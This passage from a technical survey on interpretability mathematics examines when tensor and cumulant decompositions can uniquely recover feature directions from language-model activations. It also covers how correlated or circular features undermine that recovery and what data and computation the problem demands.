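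In a *spherical Gaussian mixture*, each data point is a cluster centre plus Gaussian noise with the same variance σ² in every direction. A single observation is enough here, because we can calculate what the noise adds to the third moment. In the product of three copies of centre plus noise, terms with one or three noise factors average to zero. Terms with two leave σ² times the overall mean m, so

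E[x⊗x⊗x] − σ² × (sum over i of m⊗eᵢ⊗eᵢ + eᵢ⊗m⊗eᵢ + eᵢ⊗eᵢ⊗m)

is the sum of w_h μ_h⊗μ_h⊗μ_h, where μ_h is the centre of cluster h and eᵢ the unit vector along coordinate i. We can read σ² from the data too. The n centres vary around their mean in at most n − 1 dimensions, so if n is at most d, some direction contains only noise, and σ² is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance.

All these models are linear, in that each observation's average is a weighted sum of the vectors to recover. A *noisy-or network*, which describes how diseases cause symptoms, is not linear. Each disease present gives a symptom another chance to appear, so the probability that the symptom is absent is the product of the probabilities that each disease fails to cause it. Taking logarithms turns these products into sums, much as it does for cumulants. Janzamin and colleagues describe a tensor of logarithms of co-occurrence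 probabilities that has one main term per disease, plus smaller terms that matter less when diseases are rare. Because of these smaller terms, the tensor recovers the disease parameters only approximately. A similar approximation may be the best possible if a neural network combines features nonlinearly.

### More topics than words

If topics may be correlated in any way, higher moments can't make up for having more topics than words in the vocabulary. When each word in a document has its topic drawn separately, the words depend on the topic proportions s only through the mixture As, so even moments of every order reveal only the distribution of As. This is the same as the model of activations, except that the sources need not be independent.

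*When are Overcomplete Topic Models Identifiable?* (Anandkumar, Hsu and colleagues, 2013) changes the model so that r consecutive words share one topic. For r = 2, given the proportions sⱼ, the average outer product of such a pair is the sum of sⱼ aⱼ⊗aⱼ. Many more of the aⱼ⊗aⱼ than of the aⱼ can be linearly independent, as with the grouped indices in the previous section. The topics can still be correlated in almost any way, as long as a certain moment matrix of the proportions has full rank.

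The theorem also requires sparse topics, which each use only a few words. It must be possible to choose r words from each topic so that no two topics get the same set. For example, when r is 2, four words give six pairs, enough for six topics, and a vocabulary of 4,096 words gives 8,386,560 pairs. The dictionary's nonzero entries must also be generic.

Sparsity replaces only part of Kruskal's condition. The theorem no longer requires the Kruskal rank to grow with the number of topics, but the rank must still be at least D^r, where D is the largest number of words in any topic. With d = 4,096 words in the vocabulary and r = 2, a topic can therefore use at most 64 words. The paper also proves that topics with randomly chosen words satisfy the conditions with high probability, but its constants require each topic to have more than 16 log d words, which is 133 at d = 4,096. That exceeds the limit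 of 64, so this second result does not apply at that size.

The theorem also covers continuous observations, but it would be hard to apply to activations. It assumes that each feature direction involves few coordinates, whereas an SAE assumes that few features are active on each input. Rotating the coordinates generally destroys the first kind of sparsity but leaves the second unchanged.

### Learning a model by predicting missing tokens

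Language models learn by predicting tokens, not by decomposing moments. In *Masked prediction tasks*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2022) studied when the best possible predictor determines the parameters of the hidden Markov model that generated the data. They considered models with discrete tokens and models with Gaussian observations.

For discrete tokens, predicting the second token from the first is not enough, because the rotation problem returns. In their counterexample, all tokens are equally common and T is symmetric, so the best predictor depends only on the product OTOᵀ. For an orthogonal matrix R,

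(OR)(RᵀTR)(OR)ᵀ = OTOᵀ.

In a model with three states, a small rotation about the axis (1, 1, 1) can keep all the probabilities valid. Replacing T by T² leaves the same freedom, so predicting the third token from the first doesn't help either, and neither does predicting backwards.

Predicting two tokens jointly from a third does determine O and T. Each possible value of the third token gives a matrix of predictions for the other two, and stacking these matrices gives a third-order tensor that satisfies Kruskal's condition. The proof assumes that O and T have full rank, that the states are equally common, and that the predictor is exactly optimal.

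With Gaussian observations, a single pairwise task is enough. The best prediction depends on the probability of each state given x, which is proportional to exp(μ_h·x) when the state means have equal length. This nonlinear function determines the means up to one reflection, and the reflected solution is ruled out because it would need negative transition probabilities. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the equal-length requirement may be an artefact of the proof.

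Most current language models predict each token from all earlier ones. Multiplying the probability of the second token given the first by the probability of the third given both yields the joint probability of the second and third given the first. An exact next-token predictor therefore provides the joint predictions that the theorem requires. If a hidden Markov model of this kind had generated the text, the predictor's outputs would determine that model's parameters. This result concerns only inputs and outputs, so it does not imply that the hidden states appear as directions in the network's activations.

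### Finding three views of a network

The three-view method requires views of the activations that are conditionally independent given the hidden class. Otherwise, the average of x⊗y⊗z contains extra terms. For example, if x and y are correlated within class h, one extra term is their covariance in that class multiplied by c_h.

*Layers* are the easiest views to obtain, but they are unlikely to be conditionally independent. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so scatter in an early layer carries over into later ones. For example, if detector 2 copies detector 1, then P = [[0.3, 0], [0, 0.7]] and P₊ = [[0.13, 0], [0, 0.17]], and the eigenvectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The method fits the data perfectly, but it recovers detector 1's own output instead of the hidden cause, reporting a class that contains 30% of texts and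 on which detector 1 always fires.

Positions in a text resemble the steps of a hidden Markov model, but the hidden state would have to contain everything that links past and future activations. A transformer computes each activation partly from earlier positions, and Lubana and colleagues found that the preceding tokens can explain most of an activation's variance. Running passages of one document through the network separately avoids this direct computational link, but the passages may still share an author, a style and a subject.

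*Blocks of coordinates* can serve as views of a spherical Gaussian mixture. After a random rotation, three blocks of at least n coordinates each are independent given the class, and the class averages within each block are almost surely linearly independent. But in superposition, many features besides the chosen class affect all three blocks, so the blocks would remain correlated even given the class.

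*Separately trained models* can all read the same text. Their training randomness differs, but the text gives them much more in common than any single class could capture. It is more natural to let them share many sources. Suppose their centred activations are

x = As + u, y = Bs + v, z = Cs + t,

where the sources are independent of one another and of the noise terms u, v and t, which are also mutually independent. By the same expansion as before,

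average of x⊗y⊗z = κ₃(s₁) a₁⊗b₁⊗c₁ + … + κ₃(sₙ) aₙ⊗bₙ⊗cₙ.

The noise does not have to be Gaussian, which removes one weakness of ICA on a single model. But the sources must still be independent, and each needs a nonzero third cumulant. Anything else the three models learn in common, such as the same nonlinear response to the text, also stays in the tensor.

The theorems above concern documents, sequences and clusters, so they don't establish whether any of these choices comes close to conditional independence in a real network. One could partly test this with five separately trained models, by estimating the first model's directions once with models 2 and 3 as the other views and again with models 4 and 5. If the two estimates differed by more than sampling error, that would count against the assumptions. Agreement would be weaker evidence in their favor, because all five models could share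 the same distortion.

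## What happens when features are correlated?

Features in language are often neither independent nor mutually exclusive. A text about a dog is also about an animal, and words on one topic tend to appear together. When sources depend on one another, the third cumulant of x = As is

κ₃(x) = sum over all i, j and k of κ(sᵢ, sⱼ, sₖ) aᵢ⊗aⱼ⊗aₖ,

where κ(sᵢ, sⱼ, sₖ) is the average product of the three centred sources. Independence removes every term that involves two or more different sources. Otherwise these mixed terms remain. The tensor may still have a unique decomposition, but it need not contain the true feature directions.

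A cumulant tensor does little to identify the dictionary without some assumption about the sources. Ribot and colleagues prove that every symmetric tensor of order three or more is the cumulant of some distribution. Any invertible dictionary can therefore account for a given tensor if all forms of dependence between the sources are allowed.

### Animals and dogs

Suppose a feature "animal" is on, at strength 1, for 10% of inputs. A second feature, "dog", is on in 30% of those cases and never otherwise. Their directions a₁ and a₂ are linearly independent. The activation is then zero on 90% of inputs, a₁ on 7% and a₁ + a₂ on 3%, so the raw third moment is exactly

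0.07 a₁⊗a₁⊗a₁ + 0.03 (a₁ + a₂)⊗(a₁ + a₂)⊗(a₁ + a₂).

Kruskal's condition holds, so this is the only decomposition into two terms. It recovers a₁ and a₁ + a₂, not a₁ and a₂. The corresponding sources are "animal other than a dog" and "dog".

Both dictionaries give the same activation on every input, as with cat + car and cat − car, so better statistics would not distinguish them, and only a further assumption can favour one. A preference for sparsity favours the wrong dictionary here, which averages 0.10 active features per input, compared with 0.13 for the true one.

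The third cumulant gives almost the same answer. Its entries, with 1 for animal and 2 for dog, are

κ₁₁₁ = 0.0720, κ₁₁₂ = 0.0216, κ₁₂₂ = 0.0254, κ₂₂₂ = 0.0274.

The mixed entries are nearly as large as the dog's own cumulant. Decomposing the tensor gives the directions a₁ − 0.04a₂ and a₁ + 1.08a₂. These are close to a₁ and a₁ + a₂ because "dog" and "animal other than a dog" are nearly uncorrelated (−0.05), whereas "animal" and "dog" have a correlation of 0.53. If both features were ten times rarer, the directions would be even closer to a₁ and a₁ + a₂.

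The two terms fit the third cumulant perfectly, but this isn't evidence that the sources are independent, because in two dimensions the tensor has four distinct entries and two terms have four unknowns. The fourth cumulant has five distinct entries, and no pair of terms fits it exactly. Comparing cumulants of different orders can therefore expose a false assumption of independence.

Variation in strength could also help recover the two features. If their strengths vary independently on dog inputs and both are skewed, the third cumulant computed on those inputs alone has no mixed terms, and decomposing it gives a₁ and a₂. But a researcher would have to know which inputs involve dogs before looking for the dog feature.

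### Choosing moments or cumulants is a modelling assumption

A layer may contain both mutually exclusive features, which suit raw moments, and independent ones, which suit cumulants. If the animal–dog pair is independent of all other features, its cumulants add to theirs, so the error affects only the pair. The raw moments would also contain cross terms between the pair and every other feature, so cumulants are the better choice, although they still don't recover a₂.

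Correlation can change the recovered directions even when the features are not nested. Suppose a topic covers 5% of inputs, and two features are active only within it, each 20% of the time and independently of the other. They are active together 20 times as often as they would be if they were independent across all inputs, and their correlation is 0.19. The third cumulant gives a₁ + 0.17a₂ and a₂ + 0.17a₁ instead of the true directions a₁ and a₂. If a₁ and a₂ are perpendicular and equally long, each estimate is off by about 9°.

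Larger groups create a bigger problem. With 50 such features, the third cumulant is about 16 times as large along the sum of their directions as along any one of them. That sum is effectively a direction for the topic. People might find it easy to interpret, but it is not in the dictionary that generated the data, because the topic has no source of its own in the model.

### How far can independence be relaxed?

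Ribot and colleagues (2025) answer this question for square, invertible dictionaries. Their condition is *pairwise mean independence*: knowing the value of one source must not change the average of any other,

E(sᵢ | sⱼ) = E(sᵢ) for all i ≠ j.

It may change other properties, such as the variance. The condition is weaker than independence but stronger than zero correlation. In the cumulant tensor of the sources, it makes every entry zero that has one index i and all its other indices equal to a different j:

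κᵢⱼⱼ = 0 at order three, and κᵢⱼⱼⱼ = 0 at order four.

Under pairwise mean independence, entries such as κ₁₂₃ and κ₁₁₂₂ can take any value. With 4,096 sources, the third cumulant has 11.5 billion distinct entries. Independence sets all but 4,096 of them to zero, while pairwise mean independence sets only 16.8 million to zero. Those 16.8 million constraints are still twice the number of angles in the unknown rotation.

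A unit vector v is an eigenvector of the tensor if multiplying the tensor by v along all but one index gives a multiple of v. After whitening, the zero pattern means that every feature direction is an eigenvector. Almost every symmetric tensor with a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors has only one such set, so the dictionary is identifiable for almost all sources of this kind.

The exceptions matter in practice. For sources scaled to variance one, the zero pattern determines the dictionary

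- at order three, exactly when at most one source has a zero third cumulant;
- at order four, exactly when all the fourth cumulants κ₄(sᵢ) are different.

The fourth-order condition is stricter than in ordinary ICA. In the earlier example of a square, whose two sources have equal fourth cumulants, κ₁₁₁₂ is zero both for the true axes and for axes turned by 45°. Independence rules out the turned axes because it also requires κ₁₁₂₂ to be zero, which pairwise mean independence does not. Two on/off features that are active equally often also have equal fourth cumulants. Third cumulants seem better suited to sparse features, since an on/off feature has zero skewness only if it is active half the time.

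Some strong forms of dependence satisfy the condition. For example, each source can be a shared random scale multiplied by its own independent factor with mean zero. The sources then tend to be large in magnitude together, but the value of one does not predict the sign of another. Ordinary ICA can recover the wrong dictionary from such data, because the true dictionary is a stationary point of its objective but not necessarily the optimum. In simulations, Ribot and colleagues found that enforcing full independence could harm the estimates, while enforcing pairwise mean independence gave more stable ones.

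The condition cannot be relaxed further in this way. If only one of two sources has to be mean independent of the other, then only one axis has to be an eigenvector of the tensor. At order four, the directions with the largest and smallest fourth cumulants are both eigenvectors, and in general they are not perpendicular. Either can serve as that axis, with the second axis perpendicular to it, so the tensor allows at least two dictionaries. With more sources, the same ambiguity occurs in the plane of the two sources that don't meet the condition.

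The animal–dog pair fails the test in both directions. The average of "dog" is 0.3 when "animal" is on and 0 when "animal" is off. The average of "animal" is 1 when "dog" is on and about 0.07 when "dog" is off. So κ₁₁₂ and κ₁₂₂ are both nonzero.

We can repair one direction by replacing "dog" with r = dog − 0.3 × animal. The average of r is zero whether or not "animal" is on, and the activation becomes

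x = animal × (a₁ + 0.3a₂) + r a₂.

But "animal" is not mean independent of r, because r is nonzero only when an animal is present. The pair now lacks just one of the required conditions, and at least three dictionaries meet the other:

| First source | Its direction | Direction of the second source |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | a₁ + 0.3a₂ | a₂ |
| Dog | a₁ + 1.08a₂ | a₁ |
| Animal other than a dog | a₁ − 0.03a₂ | a₁ + a₂ |

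In each row, the second source has the same average whether the first is on or off. All three pairs describe the centred activations exactly, but none is the original pair, a₁ and a₂.

### How dependent are the features of language models?

Researchers can measure dependence only between features they have already extracted, usually with an SAE, and the extraction may hide the dependence. In the animal–dog example, if the SAE learned the sparser dictionary, the measured correlation would be −0.05 instead of 0.53. Measurements on SAE features are therefore indirect evidence about the network's own sources.

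In an appendix, *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* shows that related features occur together by counting how often pairs of features activate within 16 tokens of each other. In three example groups from Pythia-160M, on sports, clinical studies and family, features in the same group activated together far more often than chance predicts. In Gemma-2-2B, the features most associated with a given feature were more active when a new document continued the same subject than when it changed subject. The difference lasted up to 256 tokens, and randomly chosen features of similar frequency and persistence showed no such difference. The tensors use dependence at a single token, which may be weaker than dependence within a window.

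*PolySAE* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.82 between the covariance of two ordinary SAE features and how often they occur together. This alone doesn't show that features co-occur more than chance predicts, since frequent features often occur together by chance. PolySAE's decoder adds products of features to the usual sum. If a network does represent such products, each acts as an extra source that is on only when both features in the product are on, which is the same kind of nesting as in the animal–dog example.

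Position in the text is another shared influence on features. Lubana and colleagues found that activations vary in more dimensions later in a text, which suggests that more features are active there. Pooling all positions would then make features positively dependent even if they were independent at each position. Activations can also be correlated across tokens. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) relates this correlation to how many consecutive tokens an SAE feature stays active. This persistence makes neighbouring tokens less informative as samples, but by itself it creates no mixed terms in the cumulants at a single token.

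Hierarchies also seem to be common. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) builds on earlier evidence that a concept such as "dog" has a parent feature and a separate low-dimensional subspace in which each breed is a point. This resembles the first row of the table above, where one direction represents the category and another represents differences within it.

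Co-occurrence is not enough to establish a hierarchy, however. The usual test is whether the child feature is active only when the parent is, but Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) show in *Tree SAE* that unrelated features can pass. One feature was active on 20% of test tokens and had no clear meaning, yet it passed as the parent of many others. Another feature responded to words about time, such as "today" and "morning". It passed as the parent of a feature that responded to "Republican" and "Democrat", although it was only weakly active on those words. Cao and colleagues therefore also require both feature directions to align with the direction that best detects the child concept. Their SAE forces children to be active only with their parents, so the trees it learns are partly a result of its design.

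Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculates when a family of features should collapse into one direction. Suppose k child features are active, each with an individual part of length α besides what they share, and an SAE pays a penalty λ for every active feature. Using one shared direction saves k − 1 penalties and leaves a squared error of kα². It is therefore cheaper than using the children when

λ > α²k/(k − 1).

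In SAEs trained on Pythia-160m, the gaps between parent and child directions followed the predicted order, with partial correlations of −0.68 at layer 6 and −0.93 at layer 11. Results were similar on held-out data. The number of features a sparse method finds in a family therefore depends partly on the penalty researchers choose.

### Features that fill a plane or a curve

Some dependent sources may be coordinates of a single feature with several dimensions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) calls a feature *reducible* if a rotation and a shift can split it into two parts that are either independent or never active together, and *irreducible* otherwise. These two kinds of split correspond to the two cases in which cumulants or raw moments separate into terms.

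A feature might, when active, be a random point on a circle, with every angle equally likely. Rotating the plane leaves the feature's distribution unchanged, so even perfect knowledge of the activations could determine only the plane, not any directions within it. The two coordinates are pairwise mean independent, but their third cumulants are both zero and their fourth cumulants are equal, so they fail both uniqueness conditions.

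An algorithm might still return directions. If the feature is active less than half the time, its fourth cumulant is positive and equal in every direction, as it was for the three colours. Three directions 120° apart therefore fit it exactly, however we rotate them within the plane, and a researcher could mistake them for three features. Repeating the analysis on new data might reveal the mistake if the directions changed while the plane stayed the same.

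To look for irreducible features, Engels and colleagues grouped SAE directions by cosine similarity and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. They then measured how close each reconstruction came to being splittable in either way. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found the days of the week and the months arranged in circles, in calendar order.

A circle in a plot need not mean the network represents a continuous angle. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this for weekdays in *Spokes, not a Ring*, with their main results from Llama-3.1-8B. Adding a time of day to a sentence moved the activation around the circle by at most 6.3°, compared with 44° to 60° between neighbouring days, and phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Moving the activation up to halfway towards the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large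 change outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. Expressions of uncertainty between two days mostly moved activations inwards rather than into the gap between the days.

Natural text gave a similar result. Activations for the same weekday were scattered by 0.65 times the circle's radius. Gupta and colleagues then put all seven days into each context and subtracted the average, which reduced the scatter to 0.23 and left seven clusters. The context had mostly shifted all seven days together, as it would if the activations were a sum of separate contributions from context and weekday.

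Seven separate states are easier to identify than a continuous circle, but still not easy to identify within a plane. If the days were equally common and evenly spaced, their cumulants up to order six would match those of the whole circle. Order seven would be the first to depend on how the days are rotated around the circle, and Kruskal's theorem would guarantee the seven directions only from order 13. Real weekdays are slightly uneven, which could help at lower orders. The seven vectors may also be linearly independent in the full activation space. The third moment of weekday tokens could then determine them, but only if it is estimated accurately enough to capture their small differences outside the plane.

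Correlations in the training text can produce such circles. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small autoencoders to compress lists showing which words from a 10,000-word vocabulary appear in passages from Wikipedia, so the true features were known. January appears more often with December and February than with August, and the learned directions for the months formed a circle in calendar order. Related words also helped to reconstruct one another. In 81% of the test passages containing "Beatles", the autoencoder reconstructed that word better alongside the passage's other words than on its own.

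These results suggest that correlation can undermine two assumptions of the uniqueness theorems at once: independent sources and a generic dictionary.

Prieto and colleagues also found maps and circles that did not come from correlated features. A network that compared the positions of American cities learned their coordinates, and a linear readout recovered the coordinates of cities not used to fit it with an R² of 0.98. Because the map represents two numbers, a decomposition should perhaps look only for a plane there, but it should look for twelve directions in the circle of months, which represents twelve separate words. Checking whether the supposed features occur together in the data can help tell the cases apart.

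Some evidence suggests that networks represent different multidimensional features in separate subspaces. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained small transformers on sequences produced by five hidden processes, each of which needs two dimensions. When the processes were independent, the activations came to occupy about 10 dimensions, with a perpendicular plane for each process. Representing every combination separately would have taken 242 dimensions. The networks also learned separate subspaces when the processes influenced one another but became independent given the observed tokens. Even when that condition failed, the networks tended to use separate subspaces early in training, with some loss of accuracy. Perpendicular subspaces are therefore not evidence of independent sources. In these networks, the natural unit to recover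 is a plane, and choosing two axes within it would require a further assumption.

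## Can the unique answer be found with realistic data and computing time?

A uniqueness theorem assumes exact cumulants and may not provide a method for finding the decomposition. Researchers must estimate the cumulants from a finite number of tokens and then search for the directions. Even in two dimensions, recovering some dictionaries that are unique in theory takes tens of millions of observations or more. Efficient algorithms with proven guarantees also handle far fewer features than the uniqueness theorems cover.

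### Ten sources in a plane

*Identifiable but Hard to Estimate* gives a lower bound on the data needed in a problem with one unknown angle. Ten independent sources with the same known distribution feed into two coordinates, along ten lines spaced 18° apart. The unknown is the angle by which the whole arrangement is turned. We only need to find it up to multiples of 18°, because turning the arrangement by 18° changes nothing. The sources have an excess kurtosis of 4, and the full distribution of the data determines the angle. Yet any method needs at least about 60.3 million observations to guarantee an error below 4.5° with 75% probability, while a random guess would be that accurate half the time.

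The bound comes from comparing two arrangements that differ by 9°. Their squared Hellinger distance, which measures how well two distributions can be told apart from a single observation, is 4.1 × 10⁻⁹. The study proves that the number of observations required lies between 1/4 and 64 times the reciprocal of this distance, or between 60 million and 15 billion. In simulations with three to five sources, the study's estimator reached 75% at about half the reciprocal. At the same ratio, ten sources would require 120 million observations. As the number of sources grows, each extra source multiplies the requirement by about 4.6 to 10.7, according to the study.

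Low-order cumulants don't reveal the orientation of evenly spaced lines because the parts that depend on orientation cancel. Suppose q lines lie at angles θ, θ + π/q, θ + 2π/q and so on. The cumulant of order m along a direction at angle ψ is proportional to the sum of cosᵐ(θ + jπ/q − ψ) over j = 0, …, q − 1. The odd cumulants are zero because the sources are symmetric. For even m, cosᵐ(y) is a constant plus multiples of cos 2y, cos 4y, …, cos my. Each of these cosines sums to zero over the q angles unless its frequency is a multiple of 2q. If m is less than 2q, only the constant remains, so the cumulant doesn't depend on θ.

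With ten sources, no cumulant below order 20 depends on the angle. The data are visibly non-Gaussian, with an excess kurtosis of 0.6, but this value is the same in every direction.

The cancellation requires nearly perfect symmetry. If the spacings are slightly uneven and we know them, the covariance alone can reveal the angle. The number of observations needed grows as the inverse square of the resulting asymmetry in the covariance, so a very small irregularity helps little.

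### The pentagon

The toy models of Elhage and colleagues arranged five features in a plane as a regular pentagon, with 72° between neighbours. Feature strengths there are never negative, so odd cumulants need not vanish. Suppose the five sources have equal cumulants and the directions have equal length. A wave cos my now cancels over the five angles unless m is a multiple of five. If φ is the angle between the direction we measure and one of the features, the sums are:

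| Order | Frequencies in the cosine power | Sum over the five features |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1, 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0, 2, 4 | 15/8 |
| 5 | 1, 3, 5 | (5/16) cos 5φ |

The third cumulant is zero in every direction, so a third-order method would miss all five features. The fourth cumulant is the same in every direction, so it shows that the plane contains something non-Gaussian but not the pentagon's orientation. As with the circular feature in the previous section, a fourth-order method could return three spurious directions 120° apart. The orientation is still unrecoverable when the pentagon is part of a larger dictionary of independent features, because rotating the pentagon within its plane leaves the whole tensor unchanged.

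The fifth cumulant gives the orientation only if we already know that the features form a regular pentagon. In the plane, this cumulant has six distinct entries, which are too few to determine the ten unknowns of five arbitrary directions with arbitrary weights.

Without noise, sparse features in a pentagon would be easy to find by other means, because most nonzero activations would involve just one feature and a scatter plot would show five rays. Gaussian noise in the plane blurs these rays. If each feature is on for 1% of inputs and its strength equals the noise's standard deviation, the fifth cumulant reaches one standard error only after about 20 million inputs. If its strength is twice the standard deviation, about 100,000 inputs are enough.

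Unequal sources also break the symmetry. If one feature's fourth cumulant is 10% larger than the others', the fourth cumulant of the activations peaks along that feature. The peak is only about 5% above the level elsewhere, and it gives no information about the other four directions.

### Rare features

For most language-model features, the more pressing problem may be that they occur too rarely to measure accurately. A feature that is active on one token in 100,000 appears only about ten times in a million tokens. That count varies by about three between samples, so an estimate of the feature's cumulants would have an error of about 30% even if nothing else were present. To reduce the error to 1%, we would need 10,000 occurrences, or a billion tokens.

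Other features make those ten uses harder to detect. In a square dictionary without noise, whitening would scale the feature to variance one, so it would rise 316 standard deviations when active. In superposition, other features provide nearly all the variance along its direction, and it may rise only a few standard deviations above them. A feature with frequency p that rises by h standard deviations adds about ph⁴ to the excess kurtosis along its direction.

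Sampling noise can hide this signal. In Gaussian data, the standard error of the excess kurtosis along one fixed direction is √(24/N) for N independent tokens, which is about 0.005 for a million. However, a researcher who doesn't know the direction has to search for it, and the search can find directions in which chance fluctuations are much larger. For example, a single whitened activation has a length of about √d, so it alone adds about d²/N to the excess kurtosis along its own direction. With a million tokens and d = 4,096, that is about 17, even if the data are Gaussian. A method such as FastICA could then return the activation of one token as a feature.

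The table applies these estimates to a feature with a frequency of one in 100,000. The last column gives the number of tokens at which the feature's contribution exceeds that of a single token.

| Height when active, in standard deviations | Added excess kurtosis | Standard errors at one million tokens | Tokens needed in a search, d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0008 | 0.2 | 21 billion |
| 5 | 0.006 | 1.3 | 2.7 billion |
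| 10 | 0.1 | 20 | 170 million |
| 20 | 1.6 | 330 | 10 million |

At d = 768, the numbers in the last column would be 28 times smaller. The estimates are optimistic because real activations have heavier tails than Gaussian ones and neighbouring tokens are not independent.

Choosing text in which a feature is common can provide more examples of it. If a feature is active on one token in 100 in legal contracts, a million tokens from contracts contain about 10,000 examples. But we would have to guess which texts are relevant before knowing the feature, and features that share a subject may be more statistically dependent on each other in such a sample.

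### How accurate must the tensor be?

Vijayaraghavan notes that estimating a one-dimensional average to within an error of ε takes about 1/ε² samples, while estimating a moment tensor of order m can take a number that grows as d raised to a power proportional to m. An algorithm is therefore useful only if it tolerates some error in the estimated tensor.

The tolerance for error is best understood when the features are perpendicular, as they are after whitening a square dictionary. In *Polynomial-time tensor decompositions with sum-of-squares*, Ma, Shi and Steurer (2016) study a third-order tensor whose terms are perpendicular unit vectors with weight one. They arrange the error as a d × d² matrix and prove that the terms can be recovered if its largest singular value is well below one. By a rough calculation, sampling error from N tokens of whitened, nearly Gaussian activations gives a value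 of about d/√N. N should therefore be well above d², which is about 17 million at d = 4,096. Errors in the whitening would add to this.

The main result for overcomplete dictionaries is the robust version of Kruskal's theorem by Bhaskara and colleagues. It covers terms of bounded size that meet a stricter form of Kruskal's condition, in which no group of k columns may be too close to linear dependence. If the error in the tensor is smaller than ε′ divided by a certain polynomial in n, d and τ, the factor matrices are determined to within ε′, apart from order and scale. A larger τ allows the columns to be closer to dependence.

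The robust theorem does not follow from Kruskal's original argument, which matches the two decompositions one step at a time. With approximate tensors, errors accumulate over the steps, so the initial error would have to be exponentially small. Because sampling error shrinks only as 1/√N, that would require exponentially many tokens. The robust theorem reduces the requirement to a polynomial number. But with n and d in the thousands, a polynomial can still be enormous, so the theorem doesn't show that any particular dataset is large enough.

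Its condition is also impractical to check group by group. At Kruskal's limit of 6,143 features in 4,096 dimensions, there are more than 10¹⁶⁰⁰ groups of 4,096 features. Bhaskara and colleagues give a search procedure that tolerates errors, but its running time grows as exp(n² log(d/ε)) for n features, d dimensions and error ε. For 20 features in 4,096 dimensions, the exponent is in the thousands, ignoring constant factors.

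### Why the general problem is hard

Computing the rank of a tensor is NP-hard, so a method that is fast on every tensor would also give fast methods for a large class of problems that have no known fast method, including many scheduling and routing problems. Bhargava and colleagues describe a result that any system of polynomial equations can be converted quickly into a third-order tensor and a number k, such that the equations have a solution exactly when the tensor has rank at most k. Finding the rank of an arbitrary tensor is therefore as hard as solving arbitrary polynomial equations.

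Approximation has its own difficulties. The best approximation of a matrix by k rank-one terms contains the best approximation by k − 1 terms, so we can find the terms one by one. For tensors, the best single term need not be part of the best pair. A best approximation may not even exist. If a and b are linearly independent, the tensor

a⊗a⊗b + a⊗b⊗a + b⊗a⊗a

has rank three, but it is the limit, as t grows, of the rank-two tensors

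t(a + b/t)⊗(a + b/t)⊗(a + b/t) − t a⊗a⊗a.

A program that fits two terms to this tensor can reduce the error forever by making the terms larger and more nearly opposite. The robust theorem rules this out by requiring terms of bounded size. *Border rank=rank for Kruskal tensors and a Kruskal's theorem for skew decompositions* shows that a tensor satisfying Kruskal's condition exactly is never a limit of tensors of lower rank.

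Tensor decomposition is NP-hard in the worst case, but a cumulant tensor from a well-behaved dictionary may be much easier to decompose. Until 2026, nobody knew whether Kruskal's condition alone made the problem easy.

### Kruskal's theorem as an algorithm

Bhargava and colleagues took a first step with the algorithmic proof that an earlier section illustrated with five features in four dimensions. Their method lists all the ways of weighting the tensor's slices that reduce the rank as far as possible, and then reconstructs the features from this list. For a third-order tensor with n terms and Kruskal ranks k₁, k₂ and k₃, the running time is the size of the tensor's sides raised to a power proportional to

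k = 2n + 2 − (sum of the two largest Kruskal ranks).

The running time is polynomial only if k stays bounded as the tensor grows. With five features in four dimensions, k is 4 and the list contains ten lines. With 5,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, k is at least 1,810 and the list would contain more than 10¹⁴⁰⁰ lines. The method is therefore practical only when there are just a few more features than dimensions.

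Later in 2026, Sivan settled the question in *Polynomial-time Tensor Decomposition under the Kruskal Condition and the Lovitz-Petrov Generalization*, which gives a randomised polynomial-time algorithm. Given an exact tensor, the algorithm recovers all the directions with probability one under Kruskal's condition. It also does so under Lovitz and Petrov's weaker condition, which allows some crowded groups of features.

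The algorithm is simplest for a third cumulant T, where all three factor matrices are the same. Multiplying T by a vector u along one index gives a d × d matrix T(u), which equals the sum of κⱼ(aⱼ·u)aⱼaⱼᵀ over all sources j, where κⱼ is the third cumulant of source j. The steps are as follows.

1. Draw three random vectors u, v and w, and build the 3d × 3d matrix Ω = [[0, T(w), −T(v)], [−T(w), 0, T(u)], [T(v), −T(u), 0]].
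2. Find the vectors that Ω maps to zero, choose one of them at random, and cut it into three vectors u′, v′ and w′ of length d.
3. Build a second matrix Ω′ from u′, v′ and w′ in the same way.
4. Compute Ω′Ω⁻¹ within the subspace onto which Ω maps, and find its eigenvalues and eigenspaces.
5. Use each eigenspace to isolate one feature's part of Ω, and read the direction from it.

Each feature contributes a matrix of rank two to Ω, because a 3 × 3 matrix with this pattern of signs has rank two unless it is zero. Under the stated conditions, the contributions don't overlap, so Ω has rank 2n. If Ω maps a vector to zero, each feature's contribution therefore also maps that vector to zero. This forces the products of aⱼ with u′, v′ and w′ to be the same multiple ρⱼ of its products with u, v and w. Feature j's part of Ω′ is therefore ρⱼ times its part of Ω, and ρⱼ is an eigenvalue in step 4. Simultaneous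 diagonalisation uses the same principle, since each feature there also has its own ratio between two matrices.

The algorithm also gives a simple reason for Kruskal's limit. The original vectors u, v and w always satisfy the requirement in step 2, but they give ρⱼ = 1 for every feature, so they can't separate the features. The algorithm needs at least one more independent solution. Since Ω has 3d columns and rank 2n, this requires 3d − 2n ≥ 2, which is Kruskal's condition for a dictionary with the highest possible Kruskal rank.

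For five features in four dimensions, Ω is a 12 × 12 matrix. At d = 4,096 it has 12,288 rows and columns, which is small enough for an eigenvalue calculation. The new algorithm uses this matrix instead of a list of 10¹⁴⁰⁰ entries.

But it assumes exact arithmetic and an exact tensor, and Sivan's theorem does not bound the effect of errors. With an estimated cumulant, Ω would generally map no vector to zero apart from the solutions forced by its pattern, so someone would have to decide which small singular values to treat as zero. The thousands of values ρⱼ would also lie close together on a line, as the variance ratios did in the method with two contexts, so small errors could mix the eigenspaces.

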